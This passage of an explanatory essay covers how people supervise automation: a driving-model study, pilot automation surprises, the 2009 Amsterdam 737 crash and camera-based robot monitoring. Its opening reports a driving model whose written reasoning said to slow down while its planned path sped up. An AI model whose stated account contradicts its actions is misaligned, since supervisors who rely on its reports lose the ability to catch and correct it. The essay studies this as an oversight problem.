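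The models did much worse with unexpected dangers, when a supervisor would most need an accurate report. The researchers edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 of the scenes. The model trained for consistency both recognised the hazard in its text and planned a path that responded to it in only five of these scenes (7.6%), compared with three (about 4.5%) for the others. Foutter and colleagues describe this difference of two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement over an existing driving model.

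In these scenes, the consistent model responded to the hazard more often in its path than in its text (31.8% compared with 18.2%), so a supervisor would have learned more from watching the path than from reading the text. For the existing driving model, the two figures were nearly equal. When the hazard was a cyclist, the model rewarded only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. A supervisor with only the text would expect the car to brake, while one who could also see the planned speed would notice the contradiction.

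## What happens with machines in everyday use

Most people in the experiments had about an hour's experience with their robots, and a mistake made them lose at most some points or a little money. Airline pilots supervise automation for thousands of hours with their own lives at stake. They usually know the automation's goal because they entered the route and height themselves, but they have to anticipate its next action, so they need predictable behaviour more than legible behaviour.

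### Pilots surprised by their automation

An *automation surprise* happens when a crew expects an automatic system to do one thing and it does another, or does nothing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline to describe such surprises with the flight management system, which can fly a whole route the pilots have typed in. The 135 who replied sent 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. A mode determines what the automation controls, such as the rate of descent or the airspeed. Typically, the crew had chosen a rate of climb or descent, and the system switched to another mode when the airspeed went out of range. The rate could then change dramatically without anyone touching the controls.

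In another report, the crew programmed a descent, but the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier held the aircraft at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew hadn't changed the cruising height in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

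Only 15% of the pilots replied, so these reports are better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how common they are. Sarter also observed ten crews learning to fly the same aircraft. They soon mastered the standard procedures, but a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle did during an ordinary take-off might struggle to apply that knowledge to an abandoned take-off.

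In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when an aircraft's automation acts without an immediate command and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and the crew doesn't fully understand it. They found that crews seldom notice a misunderstanding from the displays, and usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the height at which it should have levelled off. The aircraft's behaviour corrects their mistake, but sometimes too late for them to recover.

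### Seventy seconds of expected behaviour

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people and injuring 120. The captain was training the first officer, who was flying, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, reconstructed the approach from the aircraft's recordings:

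| Time | What the crew saw or did | What the automation was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 09:15 | Heard a landing-gear warning at 8,000 feet, and discussed the radio altimeter | The left altimeter was probably already giving a false height |
| 09:24:13 | Began descending to reach the glide path from above | A second later, the automatic throttle entered its landing mode and cut the engines to idle |
| 09:24:36 | The safety pilot mentioned an altimeter failure, and the captain said "okay" | The throttle kept the engines at idle |
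| 09:25:04 | Passed 1,000 feet at 160 knots, the target speed at that point | The throttle kept the engines at idle |
| About 09:25:20 | Started the landing checklist | The speed fell below the new target of 144 knots, and the throttle added no power |
| 09:25:48 | Felt the controls shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift | The autopilot had been raising the nose to stay on the glide path |
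| 09:25:51 | Disconnected the throttle and set full power | The throttle had just pulled the levers back to idle after the crew pushed them forward |
| 09:26:02 | Hit the ground | |

The throttle always took its height from the left altimeter, which was reading −8 feet, so it was behaving as if the aircraft were touching down. Dekker found nothing in the material available to pilots about the throttle's reliance on that altimeter. The crew were using the right-hand autopilot, which had its own altimeter, and their manuals and training suggested that this protected the approach, so they had some reason to think the fault didn't matter.

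Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway while it was still above the glide path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time, which requires idle power. For about 70 seconds, the engines' behaviour therefore matched what the crew wanted, even though the throttle was in the wrong mode.

Bayes' rule shows why the crew could learn nothing about the throttle's mode during those 70 seconds. Suppose a pilot thought at the start that there was one chance in 10,000 that the throttle was in its landing mode. Idle engines and a falling speed were just as likely in that mode as in the one he expected, so the probability should still have been one in 10,000 at the end, however carefully he watched the engines. The evidence appeared only when the speed reached 144 knots and kept falling, when it should have stopped. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very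 hard to notice when an expected change doesn't happen, and this crew was busy with a checklist.

The cockpit display didn't make this clear either, because it showed the word "RETARD", which stood for both the landing mode and an ordinary descent at idle power. A pilot who knew the system thoroughly might have realised that the descent setting the crew had just chosen should have produced neither. The first officer was on his seventeenth flight in a 737. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the type, but experience doesn't correct a pilot's false belief about an aircraft if it always behaves as though the belief were true.

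Dekker can only infer what the crew believed, and he acknowledges that records of what people did never fully explain why they did it. The Dutch Safety Board (2010), for which he wrote his report, agrees that the approach from above hid the fault. But it says the crew should have abandoned the landing, because the airline's procedures required the aircraft to be fully prepared at 1,000 feet and it wasn't. Dekker puts more weight on the signs that made continuing seem reasonable. He objects to the manufacturer's advice after the crash, which in his view amounted to telling pilots to distrust the automation and watch it more closely.

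More legible behaviour probably would not have helped during the 70 seconds, because idle power was right for the descent and the throttle could have signalled its mode through the engines only by making the approach worse. A separate label for the landing mode might have helped. So might having the aircraft compare its two altimeters, which aircraft of this age did not do. The accident can't show whether either change would have been enough, because there was no otherwise identical flight with the change in place. The Safety Board said that every other crew known to have had similar altimeter problems had dealt with them, but those flights also differed from this one in ways besides the outcome.

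A supervisor who steps in can put the automation into an unexpected mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a crew who were too high on their approach and chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the height they had selected. The pilot noticed, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. That switched the automatic throttle to a mode in which it didn't control airspeed. This change was much harder to detect from the aircraft's behaviour than the climb had been.

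### How often surprises happen

Most automation surprises are harmless. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly in the Netherlands, who each experienced about three surprises a year. They flew a median of 28 flights a month, so they had roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

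Of the 176 pilots who said how they discovered their latest surprise, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% learned of it from an alert and 5% from a colleague. Pilots could report only the surprises they knew about, so these figures don't show what share of all surprises they catch. The question also didn't separate pilots who saw the aircraft do something odd from those who read a display.

A surprise often left the pilot's trust unchanged. Of the 180 pilots who described one, 59% reported no loss of trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a loss in the upper half of the scale. Keeping that trust may be sensible if the pilot now understands what happened, but we can't tell from the survey whether they do. Nearly two-thirds blamed a system malfunction. The researchers take this as a sign that pilots didn't understand the system, since aircraft systems are so reliable. They may often be right,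 but they didn't check the individual events, and the Amsterdam altimeter had in fact failed.

### Watching robots through cameras

The operator of a pavement delivery robot may be in another city, whereas a pilot sits inside the machine, feels it slow down and has instruments built for the job. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) describe how people oversee such robots, as well as robots that search for missing people or work in places too dangerous for humans. One operator often oversees several robots, with their camera feeds side by side on one screen. Some operators watch the feeds continuously for long periods, while others respond to alerts. Zhou and colleagues don't give a typical number of robots per operator or shift length.

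An operator who relies on alerts misses the behaviour that led up to them. If she opens the picture from a robot stopped at a kerb, the robot may be waiting for a gap in the traffic, planning a new route, or stuck. She has no list of two or three possible goals, and she hasn't seen the path that might have helped her choose between them. Alerts also cover only problems the robot can detect, and in the simulated tunnel study the robot could not detect a wrong choice of tunnel.

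Zhou and colleagues studied attention in a laboratory. Twelve people with no experience of the system each spent eight minutes watching recordings of two real robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway for a missing person. Each robot had one camera on the ceiling, one on its head and one on its gripper. An eye tracker recorded where people looked, and afterwards they explained some of their glances. They couldn't intervene, and the researchers asked them to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked.

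For each kind of activity, the researchers calculated

attraction = share of glances towards the other robot / share of time spent on the activity.

If a robot spent 20% of the session grasping things and attracted 30% of the glances while doing so, grasping would score 1.5, its share of glances divided by its share of time. Precise arm and hand movements scored above 1, while driving and standing still scored below 1. A supervisor with the same viewing habits might miss a delivery robot's wrong turn because another robot was opening a door.

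In interviews, participants described paying steady attention when they understood what a robot was doing and watching more passively when they didn't. One got bored when a robot was stuck, then took an interest again when it seemed to have found something. This is worrying because a robot that the supervisor doesn't understand may be the one that requires her attention. The evidence is tentative, since it comes from what 12 people remembered, and one of them couldn't tell whether the replay had helped him remember or made him "fake remember". Zhou and colleagues recognise that confusion may also have the opposite effect and make people look more closely.

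If legible behaviour does hold attention, it may be a drawback when one person watches several robots. Zhou and colleagues imagine a hospital where one robot is doing something risky and the others should avoid distracting the operator. A robot that takes a wide path to reveal an unimportant destination could draw the operator's attention away at the wrong moment. Experiments on legible motion have rarely tested this, because participants usually watched only one robot.

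The camera view can also remove the information that legible motion is supposed to provide. Planners that adapt a path to the observer's viewpoint are designed for someone who sees the robot from outside. If she watches through a camera on the robot, an early drift to the left appears only as a corridor sliding to the right. If the camera is on a head that can turn, she may not be able to tell whether the robot is changing course or looking around. In a general essay in Sarter and Woods's report, Woods uses the term "keyhole effects" for the difficulty of monitoring a changing system through the narrow opening of a computer screen.

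### Delay, lost contact and several robots at once

Underwater robots are an extreme case because contact with them is intermittent. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) point out that an operator may then see several possible explanations for a robot's behaviour. In one of their examples, an operator asks a robot why it is spiralling upwards and learns that it is doing so to get a satellite position fix. The spiral would look much the same to her if the robot were abandoning its mission. Hastie and colleagues cite a study in which a program that answered such questions, used alongside a status display, improved operators' awareness of the situation.

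Hastie and colleagues did not measure how a delayed picture affects anticipation, but a delay can make early movement more valuable, provided that the operator sees it. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the robot. An ordinary turn gives her 10 seconds' warning and a legible one gives her 12, so both are enough without a delay. If the picture arrives half a second late and her command takes another half-second to reach the robot, the useful warning falls to 9 and 11 seconds, and only the legible turn leaves her enough time.

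A supervisor is less likely to see a movement that shows what a robot plans to do if she has many robots to watch. Suppose she looks at each robot in turn for 5 seconds, and one of them drifts left for 2 seconds before a junction. With two robots, she has a 70% chance of seeing at least part of the drift and a 30% chance of seeing all of it. With twelve, the chances fall to about 12% and 5%. Real operators probably don't check their robots in a fixed order, and one who knew which robot was nearing a junction could look there first. But she would need to know the robot's route, or at least its position, before she could learn anything from its movement.
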